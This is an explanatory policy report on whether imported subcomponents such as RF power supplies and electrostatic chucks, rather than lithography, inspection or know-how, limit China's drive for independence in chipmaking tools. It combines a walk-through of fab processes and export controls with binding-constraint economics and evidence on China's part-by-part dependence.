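# Whether subcomponents are the binding constraint on China's independence in chipmaking tools

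## What machines and parts does making an advanced AI chip require?

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns blank silicon discs, called wafers, into chips. A chip factory, or fab, puts each wafer through hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the think tank IAPS. One machine can cost from $5 million to nearly $400 million, and together the machines make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. China buys more of them from the leading foreign makers than any other country does, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have withheld a growing list of these machines from China. The Chinese government wants a chip industry that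 uses no foreign machines, and analysts disagree about whether the main obstacle is the imported parts inside Chinese-built machines, lithography, inspection, or the know-how to run a production line.

The industry calls a complete chipmaking machine a tool, and the company that designs and assembles it a toolmaker. A subcomponent is any part or subsystem inside a tool, from a valve to a projection lens. A node, such as 7nm, is a generation of chip manufacturing, and the number is no longer a physical length.

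### One trip round the fab

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a wafer, and most layers require a similar series of steps, usually starting with deposition. A deposition tool lays a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor across the whole wafer, in the most demanding cases one atomic layer at a time. McGuire (2025), a former US official who favours tighter export controls, testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that a single layer too many or too few can ruin a production run.

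The next step is lithography, which prints the pattern. A machine called a track coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A scanner then projects a shrunken image of a patterned plate (the photomask) onto the resist, one small field after another, and the track develops the resist into a stencil. How fine the stencil can be depends largely on the wavelength of the light and the quality of the optics. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses 193 nm light, with water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners. A fab without EUV can still print finer features through multi-patterning, which builds up one layer using several exposures or added etching and deposition steps. This increases the fab's need for the other tools as well.

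An etcher cuts the stencil's pattern into the film underneath. Dry etching uses a plasma, a gas so energised that its atoms have lost electrons, while wet etching uses liquid chemicals. According to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to lesser-known chip suppliers, the most advanced chips need dry etching because it is faster and produces finer detail, though wet etching can be cheaper and gentler on the wafer.

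If the layer forms part of a transistor, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and a thermal tool briefly heats the wafer to repair the resulting damage. Cleaning tools remove residue after most of these steps. Polishing tools grind the surface flat with a pad and an abrasive liquid, because a scanner can focus only on a very flat surface.

Metrology and inspection tools check the wafer without adding or removing material. Metrology tools measure line widths, film thickness and overlay, which is how accurately one printed pattern lines up with the one below. Inspection tools detect particles and broken features. Engineers use the readings to correct a faulty step before many more wafers pass through it.

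The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. Process integration is the work of getting all the steps to work together, and yield is the share of chips on the finished wafer that work. For an AI chip, a packaging plant then cuts out the processors and mounts them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other fabs make with broadly the same classes of tool.

### Inside a plasma etcher

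An etcher processes wafers in a small vacuum chamber that usually holds one at a time. A robot brings the wafer in through an antechamber that keeps out the air. Gases then flow in, electrical power turns them into plasma, and the plasma's ions and reactive atoms remove the exposed film as waste gas. Each stage depends on parts the toolmaker may have bought from another company.

Pumps and valves control the pressure in the chamber. A dry pump removes most of the air, and a turbomolecular pump, which works like a fast-spinning turbine, then lowers the pressure much further. Both keep running during the etch to remove waste, while a valve at the exhaust opens and closes slightly to keep the pressure constant. SMC, which makes such valves, says they must be leak-free, clean and resistant to corrosion. A leaking valve lets in air that alters the chemistry, and a corroding one sheds metal onto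 the wafer.

Gas flow controllers meter the etching gases, commonly compounds of fluorine or chlorine. Each controller measures the gas passing through it and continually adjusts a small valve, because the ratio of the gases determines which material the plasma removes.

The radio-frequency (RF) power supply must meet perhaps the hardest requirements. One generator creates the plasma and sets its density, and a second typically applies a bias at the wafer, which pulls the ions straight down and gives the trench vertical walls. The plasma's impedance, its opposition to alternating current, shifts whenever gas flow, chemistry, pressure or power changes, and a poorly matched load reflects power back towards the generator. A matching network between the generator and the plasma retunes to compensate. Advanced Energy, which makes these supplies, describes recipes that change conditions abruptly,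 often without switching the plasma off, while ion energy has to stay the same from one wafer to the next. The requirements are also getting stricter. Yole Group's *Critical subsystems suppliers are the superstars of the semiconductor supply chain*, a market analysis, links this to memory chips with more layers, which need more and shorter process steps. It names Advanced Energy, MKS Instruments and COMET as the competing suppliers.

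An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer by electrical attraction instead of clamps. It also has to keep the wafer at an even temperature from centre to edge, because the etching rate varies with temperature. It usually does this with coolant inside the chuck and a thin layer of helium behind the wafer. Ceramic rings, liners and windows surround the chuck. They face the same plasma as the wafer, so they must erode slowly and shed almost no particles. These parts still wear out, as do chucks. Technetics, which makes chamber parts, counts both new and refurbished chuck pedestals in its total of more than 12,000. A fab that owns an etcher still needs a steady supply of parts.

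These parts affect one another. If the pressure drifts, the plasma, the load on the power supply and the wafer's temperature all change. A substitute part has to behave like the original in a particular recipe over thousands of wafers, which is harder than matching the original's data sheet.

Other tools draw on many of the same families of parts, and lithography and inspection add optics and precise motion.

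| Family | Typical parts | Tools that rely on it heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumps, gate valves, seals, pressure gauges | Etching, deposition, implantation, EUV |
| Gas and liquid delivery | Flow controllers, regulators, valves, filters | Etching, deposition, cleaning, tracks |
| Electrical power | RF generators, matching networks, high-voltage supplies | Etching, plasma deposition, implantation |
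| Wafer holding and handling | Chucks, heaters, robots | Nearly all |
| Chamber materials | Ceramic, quartz and silicon rings, liners, windows | Etching, deposition, thermal tools |
| Light and optics | Lasers, lenses, mirrors, detectors | Lithography, metrology and inspection |
| Motion | Wafer stages, bearings, position sensors | Lithography, metrology and inspection |
| Sensing and control | Temperature sensors, controllers, chips | All |

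### From raw material to fab

The supply chain has five tiers. At the bottom, materials companies produce products such as high-purity ceramic powder, quartz and optical crystals. Part makers shape these into rings, valve bodies or lens elements. Subsystem makers combine parts into a module with one job, such as an RF generator or a complete projection lens. The toolmaker designs the machine around those modules, writes its software and assembles it. The fab buys the machine and works with the toolmaker's engineers to develop the recipes that run on it.

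Toolmakers make only some components in-house and often buy half or more from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Some suppliers are much harder to replace than others. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML has told investors that it could not effectively stay in business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. However, McGuire points out that toolmakers often design tools to accept competing subcomponents from several vendors, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of such subsystems.

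So a tool's brand is a poor guide to where its parts were made. A Chinese etcher may use an American power supply and Japanese valves, and advanced tools from ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron contain subcomponents that only US firms make. Localization, which means replacing a foreign product with one made in China, can advance at one tier of the supply chain while China still depends on foreign suppliers at the tier below.

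### The companies

Five toolmakers hold 80–85% of the world market. Three are American: Applied Materials sells tools for most steps other than lithography and tracks, Lam Research specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA makes metrology and inspection tools. Tokyo Electron competes with Applied and Lam in several classes of tool and also makes tracks. It and another Japanese firm, Screen, together held 96% of the track market in the data Lin used, which dates from about 2021. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, where Japan's Nikon and Canon sell mainly older types of scanner. Chinese customers paid the five companies $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their combined revenue.

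Among Chinese toolmakers, NAURA makes the broadest range of tools, including those for etching, deposition and cleaning. It rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to a ranking, based partly on estimates, that China Services Info reported in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self sufficiency*. AMEC, ranked 13th, is best known for plasma etchers. SMEE, in Shanghai, is the established Chinese maker of lithography machines. SiCarrier is owned by the Shenzhen city government, works closely with the technology company Huawei and has affiliates working on many types of tools. One affiliate, Yuliangsheng, had reportedly built a prototype DUV scanner by 2025, which the chipmaker SMIC was testing.

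SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker and its most advanced producer of logic chips, the category that includes AI processors. CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory used to build HBM, and YMTC is its leading maker of NAND flash storage. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips and, according to the congressional committee, also directs a network of nominally independent fabs.

### The controls, 2019 to 2026

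In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, which lists foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. But the presumption of refusal covered only tools "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below. Officials approved 110 and denied 22 of the 196 applications that one toolmaker filed for SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024.

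On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, imposed broad controls. It restricted tools essential for making advanced chips and certain parts for those tools, and limited how US persons could help advanced chip production in China. For logic chips, "advanced" means 16/14nm and below.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed in principle to follow in January 2023. Japan's licence requirements took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September (Caixin Global, 2025). By the end of the year the Dutch rules had stopped exports of ASML's three best immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, but most Chinese fabs could still buy the older NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS added more tools to its list and extended the licence requirement to Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, to make rerouting harder.

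The December 2024 package covered HBM and 24 more types of tool, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also expanded the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to foreign tools that contain components, such as chips, that no one can make without US technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip, so the rule's formal reach is very wide, but 33 countries are exempt, including Japan and the Netherlands.

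In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

The allies match the United States far more closely on some of these measures than on others. The comparison below follows McGuire's November 2025 account.

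| What the control covers | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Items: listed tools, whoever in China buys them | Restricts EUV and other tools essential for advanced chips | Largely the same list |
| Buyers: particular fabs | Blocks all US tools, advanced or not, to advanced fabs | Restrict some additional tools, not all |
| Parts: subcomponents for Chinese toolmakers | Blocks sales to most large toolmakers through the Entity List | Restrict only parts specially designed for tools on the country-wide list |
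| Servicing: maintenance at advanced fabs | Bars US persons; US companies have withdrawn support | Largely unrestricted |

A control on items is the simplest to enforce, because the seller only needs to know what the machine is and that it is going to China. It works less well for equipment that suits both old and new nodes, such as the NXT:1980i. A control on buyers covers that equipment but depends on identifying the buyer correctly. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington restricted only later rose by about $2 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP says this may be a shift to substitute buyers, but does not allege that Lam broke any law. US rules also control end use, which covers some of these cases. IAPS explains that an exporter may need a licence to sell to an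 unlisted customer if the goods are likely to be used to make advanced AI chips or develop chipmaking tools.

Controls on parts and servicing apply to machines that China builds or already owns. US and allied rules differ most on these controls, so a Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can often still buy from a Japanese or European one. The MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their rules, was still a bill before the US Congress in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) reported that the Netherlands was resisting it.

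## What would make one input the binding constraint?

An input is the binding constraint on production if more of it would raise output now, while more of any other input would not. This definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "bottleneck". A chipmaker can run short of an input, lobby for it, and still make no more chips when it arrives, because something else was already limiting production.

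The simplest economic model of this is a production function with fixed proportions, in which no input can stand in for another. Output is the smallest of the amounts that each input would allow on its own:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

Here xᵢ is the available quantity of input i, and aᵢ is the quantity that one unit of output requires.

### A worked example

A hypothetical country wants to build chip production lines. One line needs 10 scanners, 40 etchers and 8 inspection tools. Each year the country can obtain 5 scanners, 200 etchers and 16 inspection tools, some made at home and some imported. That is enough scanners for half a line, enough etchers for five and enough inspection tools for two. Scanners are the binding constraint because they limit the country to half a line a year.

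The shadow price of an input measures how much that input limits output. AIMMS's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of a guide to optimisation, defines it as the rate at which the objective changes when a constraint loosens by one unit. The objective here is the number of lines, and one more scanner would add a tenth of a line, so that is a scanner's shadow price. Etchers and inspection tools have a shadow price of zero, since a hundred more of either would still leave the country with half a line. These values hold only over a range. With 20 scanners a year the country could build two lines, but a 21st would add nothing because there would be no inspection tools left to go with it.

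Now suppose the country also has 60 scanners in storage. Inspection then replaces scanners as the binding constraint and limits the country to two lines. If a foreign supplier then stops selling one part that goes into etchers, the toolmakers can finish only 60 etchers instead of 200. That is enough for one and a half lines, so the missing part becomes the binding constraint.

| Case | Lines the scanners allow | Lines the etchers allow | Lines the inspection tools allow | Lines built | Binding constraint |
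|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly supply only | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | Scanners |
| With 60 stockpiled scanners | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Inspection |
| With the stockpile, but an etcher part missing | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | The etcher part |

The size of a shortage is a poor guide to whether it binds. If the missing part had only halved the supply of etchers, to 100, the country would still have had enough for two and a half lines and would have built the same two as before. The toolmakers would have lost half their sales with no effect on chip production. Price is also a poor guide, because the loss from a missing part depends on the value of the production line it holds up, so a cheap valve can bind as hard as a costly laser.

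### The horizon, the goal and the imports

Which input is the binding constraint can change over time because stockpiles run out. At two lines a year, the country uses 20 scanners and receives 5, so the 60 in storage last four years. From the fifth year, scanners are the binding constraint again and limit the country to half a line a year. If the etcher part is missing throughout, the country uses only 15 scanners a year, and the stockpile lasts six years.

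After six years the country has nine lines whether or not the part was missing, because it has had 90 scanners in both cases. The missing part delayed some of the lines, so they produced about a sixth less in that time than they could have, but it did not reduce their final number. The part is therefore the binding constraint in the first year, but the scanner is the binding constraint on the number of lines after six years.

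China does have such a stockpile. According to McGuire, it bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. But stored scanners help only as long as China can keep them running, and McGuire thinks it probably could not without ASML's servicing.

The binding constraint also depends on the goal. If the country only wants a domestic etcher that works at some node, it needs that etcher's parts and a sound design, and the supply of scanners is irrelevant. A whole line needs every class of tool, in quantities that depend on the node. Suppose the lines in the example make 28nm chips. A 7nm line of the same capacity might need 20 scanners, 120 etchers and 12 inspection tools, because multi-patterning repeats many steps, and perhaps only 90 of the 200 etchers could run a 7nm process reliably. With the scanner stockpile and no missing parts, the country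 could then build three-quarters of a line, and the constraint would be etchers instead of inspection tools, which were the constraint at 28nm with the same machines.

Making AI chips in volume takes more than a production line for processors. Each AI chip also needs HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output, just as the scarcest input to the line limits how many processors it can make. A country with too little HBM can't make more AI chips by adding another processor line.

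The binding constraint also depends on whether imports continue. McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90nm chips, a node that dates from 2004, whereas SMIC makes 7nm chips with imported machines. So the constraint on China's output today can differ from the constraint on its tool independence (equipping and running a fab without foreign tools, parts or servicing). If a Chinese toolmaker can't get a part for its etcher, it loses a sale, but the fab may be unaffected as long as it can buy a foreign etcher.

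The strict definition also has a gap when the goal is full independence. Suppose imports stop, and the country can make neither scanners nor inspection tools of the necessary quality. Output is zero and would stay at zero if the country gained only one of the two, so by that definition neither binds. The date of independence then depends on whichever input takes longest to develop. If etcher parts need four years, inspection tools six and scanners ten, the country becomes independent in ten years. Halving the time for parts would not bring that date forward.

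### When quality multiplies

The fixed-proportions model counts an etcher as one etcher however well it works. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model around quality instead, and named it after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of n tasks. Each has a quality q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Leaving out capital, expected output is

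output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, one weak step lowers the value of all the others. In Kremer's example, halving quality in two tasks cuts output by 75%, and the gain from better quality in every other task falls by the same share. People in the other tasks then have less reason to improve, which lowers output further. Quantity also cannot make up for quality within a single production chain. For example, a fab cannot replace an etcher that cuts straight trenches with two that cut crooked ones.

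In this model, a constraint can be more or less binding. Suppose a process has six steps, five with a quality of 0.9 and one with 0.5, so that about 30% of the maximum value survives. Raising the weak step by 0.1 lifts the figure to 35%, while raising one of the others by 0.1 lifts it to 33%. Improving the weak step helps most, but improving another step also helps, which it would not do with fixed proportions. A fab probably combines features of both models, because the number of lines it can equip depends on counts of tools, much as in the worked example, while yield behaves more like Kremer's product of qualities.

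In a variant of the model where tasks are done in sequence, a late mistake destroys more than an early one because more work has already gone into the product. The same faulty valve therefore does more damage in a tool that handles nearly finished wafers, and inspection is valuable partly because it lets a fab stop working on bad wafers.

When one step in production is weak, a producer can normally buy that input elsewhere. Kremer argues that trade restrictions, especially limits on quantity, can paralyse production by preventing this. McDonald's in Russia could not find good enough beef locally and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own beef production. Huawei's close work with the toolmaker SiCarrier looks like a similar response. Kremer also describes a drawback of this approach, which is that a company that makes more of its own inputs has more steps at which production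 can fail.

All of this assumes that the inputs are complements. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later paper on economic development, finds under the same assumption that a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output substantially. Where a fab can substitute, as when it uses multi-patterning instead of EUV, losing an input makes chips more expensive before it makes them impossible to produce.

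### A lens is also a part

Parts, lithography and inspection overlap as possible constraints on China, because the Zeiss lens in an ASML scanner is itself a subcomponent. If China cannot build an immersion scanner because it cannot make the lens, it is correct to call either lithography or a subcomponent the constraint.

US lawmakers tend to define chokepoints broadly. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the US congressman Baumgartner proposed that government agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning any tool or component that China and other countries of concern do not make in high volume at comparable quality. The candidates he listed include electrostatic chucks, RF generators and matching networks, as well as deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. Similarly, the chairmen of two House committees, in a 2026 letter quoted by India Weekly, defined chokepoints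 as all the equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce itself. These definitions suit a control list, which should leave no gaps, but they don't help identify the binding constraint because nearly every candidate qualifies.

The claim that subcomponents are the binding constraint therefore needs two readings:

- **The narrow reading** covers parts for etching, deposition and similar tools, such as those for cleaning and ion implantation. These parts include pumps, valves, gas flow controllers, RF power supplies, chucks and chamber ceramics.
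- **The broad reading** covers every part of every tool. It adds the lenses, light sources and wafer stages of scanners, and the optics and detectors of inspection tools.

McGuire uses the word broadly. His list of subsystems runs from vacuum pumps and RF generators to multi-layer optics and precision stages.

The narrow reading would be false if Chinese fabs could get all the RF generators and valves they wanted but still could not increase their output of advanced chips because they lacked scanners. The broad reading is much harder to refute, since almost any tool that China cannot build will lack some part. It would still be false if Chinese toolmakers had all the parts but could not build a working machine from them, or if the fabs had every machine but could not raise their yields.

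The broad reading also has no natural stopping point. A lens needs special crystal and polishing equipment, and their makers have suppliers too, so the blame can always move down a tier. One test is to suppose that China could freely buy one part and nothing else changed. If its toolmakers could then ship the tool in volume, the part was the obstacle. If only the complete foreign machine would help, the obstacle is the toolmakers' ability to design and integrate a tool. If even the complete machine would not raise output, the problem lies in the fab or in some other input.

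### Tests for a binding constraint

No one can observe a fab's shadow prices directly. Development economists have the same difficulty with whole economies, and their methods carry over fairly well. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advise governments that cannot fix everything at once to choose the reform with the largest direct effect on welfare and growth, which need not be the one that removes the largest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily might gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its companies see little worth investing in. By the same logic, the chipmaking part with the lowest localization rate or the widest technical gap need not be the one that limits output.

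Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how to tell the difference. Both countries had low savings and investment in the 1990s. In Brazil, real overnight interest rates exceeded 30% in 1998, the country had borrowed as much as it could abroad, and growth rose and fell with access to foreign money. This suggests that a lack of savings was holding Brazil back. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, its banks were lending to companies in neighbouring countries, and a surge in money sent home by emigrants did not raise investment, so more savings would have changed little there.

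A diagnosis can also go out of date. The Dominican Republic got around its main constraint with modest reforms and grew fast for more than a decade, until a banking crisis exposed the weakness of its institutions. Hausmann and colleagues take this as a sign that other constraints tighten as an economy grows.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) made the approach more systematic, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out its four tests. Each test has a counterpart in chipmaking.

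Buyers should be willing to pay a lot for a binding input. But Santos and Hani warn that market prices become uninformative under rationing, such as credit ceilings or power cuts. Export controls are also a form of rationing, so ASML's usual price for a scanner does not show what a Chinese fab would pay for one it cannot legally buy. Grey-market premiums and hoarding are better evidence, though a buyer may also hoard an input just because it expects to lose access to it.

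If an input is the binding constraint, output should rise when supply of that input eases and fall when it tightens. This test deserves the most weight because it comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint. It is hard to apply here because stockpiles delay the response, and the October 2022 controls restricted tools, parts and the work of US engineers at the same time.

If an input is the binding constraint, companies should be spending money and effort to get around it. McGuire describes how Chinese toolmakers that lost access to American parts kept buying from suppliers in allied countries. This suggests that the toolmakers needed the parts, but to the extent that they could replace the American ones, losing the American supply did not limit their output.

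If one input is the binding constraint, products that use a lot of it should do worse than products that use little. This is the "camels and hippos" test, whose name comes from an essay by Hausmann quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippos, which suggests that water is scarce. NAND flash relies heavily on etching and deposition, while 7nm logic depends more on fine lithography. Chinese flash makers should therefore struggle most if etching parts are the constraint, and logic makers should struggle most if lithography is. This comparison can only be rough, because US rules do not treat all Chinese chipmakers alike.

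The tests can mislead when an analyst applies them to one candidate at a time. Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context. Santos and Hani answer that an input binds only if it is scarcer than the inputs that work alongside it. Testing this for chipmaking tools means comparing parts, lithography, inspection and know-how against the same goal, over the same time period and under the same assumption about imports.

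## Why do some analysts see imported parts as the real bottleneck?

The argument that parts are the bottleneck starts with the success of Chinese toolmakers. Three of them ranked among the world's twenty largest by sales in 2025, up from one in 2022, according to TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026). AMEC has more than 8,800 processing chambers on over 220 production lines, and its chairman wants it to cover 60% of high-end tool categories within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Chinese companies can design machines that fabs will buy, at least in etching and deposition.

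Chinese toolmakers buy many of their machines' parts from other companies. The parts that are hardest to make come from a small number of American, Japanese and European companies. A new supplier usually needs years to prove that its version works as well, and a tool cannot ship if it lacks even one part. If this is all true, Chinese toolmakers can build only as many machines as their foreign suppliers allow. More money, engineers or orders would not increase output until the missing parts arrived.

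This narrow reading of the thesis leaves out parts for scanners and inspection tools. It is true only if a toolmaker cut off by one foreign supplier cannot turn to another.

### What the proponents claim

An early version of this argument appears in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It listed five things that could help Chinese toolmakers catch up: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, engineers returning from abroad, and fabs willing to help refine new tools. It said that companies cannot make tools without components, just as chipmakers cannot make chips without tools.

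That makes components necessary, but every input is necessary when inputs are needed in fixed proportions, and CSET did not rank components above the other four. Most of the parts it suggested controlling were for lithography, such as EUV light sources and optics. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using imports to skip years of expensive development. CSET also urged Washington to work out which components were chokepoints, which suggests that nobody had a good list in 2021.

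In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP made a much stronger claim about whole tools than about parts. It wrote that without the equipment that the five leading toolmakers sell to China, Chinese production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". It said restricting components "will slow" Chinese companies in replacing foreign tools, because they would have to develop more of the parts themselves. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to ask the industry which components are crucial, list them, and update the list every year. CSET had recommended such a list four years earlier, but it still did not exist.

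McGuire testified a month later at a hearing on tools and their subcomponents. He called US controls on chipmaking equipment the "single biggest constraint" on China's chipmaking, and the largely unrestricted sale of allied parts a "significant loophole". If Chinese toolmakers can still buy those parts, a shortage of them is not what limits the toolmakers today. McGuire argued that it could be, and proposed extending the foreign direct product rule to all Chinese toolmakers to cut off the allied supply.

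Ball (2025) made a similar case at the same hearing in *Export Control Loopholes*. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, warned that uncontrolled components let Chinese companies rebuild advanced tools themselves, and that US and allied companies may legally sell China even some parts of EUV machines. But he also said most people consider the EUV ban the most important chokepoint.

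In the letter of February 9, 2026, eight members of Congress from both parties warned that China was using American and allied subcomponents, "such as electrostatic chucks", to build its own tools, and that it could eventually make the controls irrelevant by replacing foreign tools entirely (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). They asked the administration to press allies, with deadlines, for countrywide controls on every tool and subcomponent that China cannot make. But they also called advanced lithography equipment "the most important chokepoint in the supply chain". One signatory, John Moolenaar, went further that April and called the EUV ban the most important chokepoint "by a wide margin" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026).

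These proponents claim that parts are useful leverage, which is a weaker claim than saying parts are strictly the binding constraint. Cutting off an input can raise China's costs and slow it down even if some other input limits its chip output. The proponents mostly worry that importing parts may eventually let China do without foreign tools. Allen (2025) was similarly measured about the effect so far, telling the Senate in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that recent controls had made life harder "in many ways" for Chinese toolmakers, which can no longer legally obtain American subcomponents or expertise.

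CSET analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen have since written that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint", as quoted in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*.

### How dependent is China, part by part?

The clearest figures are for RF power supplies. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that Chinese companies had less than 7% of the Chinese market in 2023, according to *招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), the draft prospectus of Hengyunchang, the leading Chinese maker. *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026), a note on the company by the broker Huajin Securities, puts the share below 12% in 2024 and says the American companies MKS and Advanced Energy dominate the world market. Both documents accompanied a sale of Hengyunchang's shares, which are easier to sell if the company has a large gap in the market to fill, so the figures deserve some caution.

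Much of the domestic supply also seems to come from one company, Hengyunchang. Huajin Securities estimates the Chinese market at 6.56 billion yuan in 2024, so a 12% domestic share would be about 790 million yuan. Hengyunchang's total revenue that year was 541 million yuan, some of it from other products.

Besides keeping up with the plasma's shifting load, the newest of these power supplies must pulse between several power levels and shape the waveform that sets the ions' energy, according to Abachy's *Yole Semiconductor Equipment Subsystems Suppliers Drive Production*. Every unit must also behave the same way, so that a fab can take a recipe tuned on one etcher and run it on fifty others. GMT8 Press, a financial news service, calls this "precise replication" and says that Hengyunchang took ten years to release three generations of product, the second of which can support 28nm processes.

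The best available figures on electrostatic chucks show how concentrated the market is. The top five suppliers had 77% of world sales in 2024 (QYResearch, 2025). For etcher chucks alone, the top three had about 58% in 2025 (QYResearch, *Global Electrostatic Chuck for Semiconductor Etch Equipment Market Research Report 2026*). Most of the leading makers are Japanese, including NGK, TOTO and Kyocera, but Entegris of the United States and MiCo of South Korea are also among them. Much of the difficulty is in the material, because the maker has to bury electrodes in a ceramic plate that stays flat, conducts heat evenly, withstands high voltage and survives the plasma.

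Silicon rings and other silicon chamber parts must be extremely pure and wear slowly. Zhenbao Technology (2026), a Chinese producer of chamber parts, reported in a filing for its stock-market listing that the largest Chinese maker has 2.5% of the market. The combined Chinese share must be higher, but no single Chinese company could replace the foreign suppliers soon.

Chinese companies do much better with machined metal parts. *深度受益半导体设备多腔化趋势，加热盘业务放量在即* (2026), a broker's report on the parts maker Xianfeng Jingke, counts it among the few Chinese companies that make key parts in volume for etching and deposition tools at 7nm and below. The company supplies chambers, liners and gas distribution plates to NAURA, AMEC and the deposition toolmaker Piotech, but is still developing ceramic heaters and electrostatic chucks. Machined parts are easier to source in China partly because the toolmaker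 usually designs them itself and gives the drawings to a workshop. A valve or power supply is a standard product with its own technology, and its maker has to win over many customers.

| Part | Best figure on supply | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| RF power supplies | Chinese makers: under 12% of the Chinese market, 2024 | Fast control of a changing plasma, and identical behaviour from unit to unit |
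| Electrostatic chucks | Top five makers: 77% of world sales, 2024 | Ceramic materials, even temperature, long life |
| Silicon chamber parts | Largest Chinese maker: 2.5% of the market | Purity, slow wear, few particles |
| Machined metal chamber parts | Chinese makers supply tools for 7nm and below in volume | Precision, surface treatment, cleanliness |

Ceramic parts other than chucks seem to fall in between. Suzhou Kema's *2024年年度报告* (2025), the annual report of a Chinese ceramics maker, lists NAURA, AMEC, Piotech and the lithography company SMEE as customers, and Kyocera, NGK and America's CoorsTek among its peers. So if the narrow reading is right, the bottleneck is a few difficult families of parts, not parts in general. RF power and chucks look like the best candidates.

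### Why a new part takes years to qualify

Qualification means showing that a part works in a particular tool and process. The part maker tests it on a bench against the specification. The toolmaker fits it to a chamber in its own laboratory and compares the results with those from the original part. Then a fab has to try it alongside an identical machine with the original part, first on test wafers and later on small batches of real ones. Engineers can't be sure the part works until the finished chips have been tested electrically. Since a wafer can spend months in the fab, that final comparison takes months even when nothing goes wrong.

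Reliability takes longer still, for a statistical reason. Suppose a fab wants 95% confidence that a power supply runs for at least 10,000 hours between failures on average. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance that a power supply which only just meets that standard gets through t hours of testing without one is

P(no failures) = e^(−t/10,000)

This falls to 5% at about 30,000 hours. One unit would have to run without a failure for almost three and a half years to reach that total, while ten units together would need about four months. The calculation leaves out gradual wear, which appears only with age, so testing more units at once does not reveal it sooner.

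An established supplier has a large advantage because thousands of its units are already running in fabs and adding to its track record every hour. A newcomer has few units in the field, so fabs have little reason to trust it and few more get installed. Trying a newcomer's part is also risky, because a bad one can ruin wafers worth far more than the money saved by buying it. CSET noted in 2021 that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to help them refine whole tools, and part makers were one step further from the fab.

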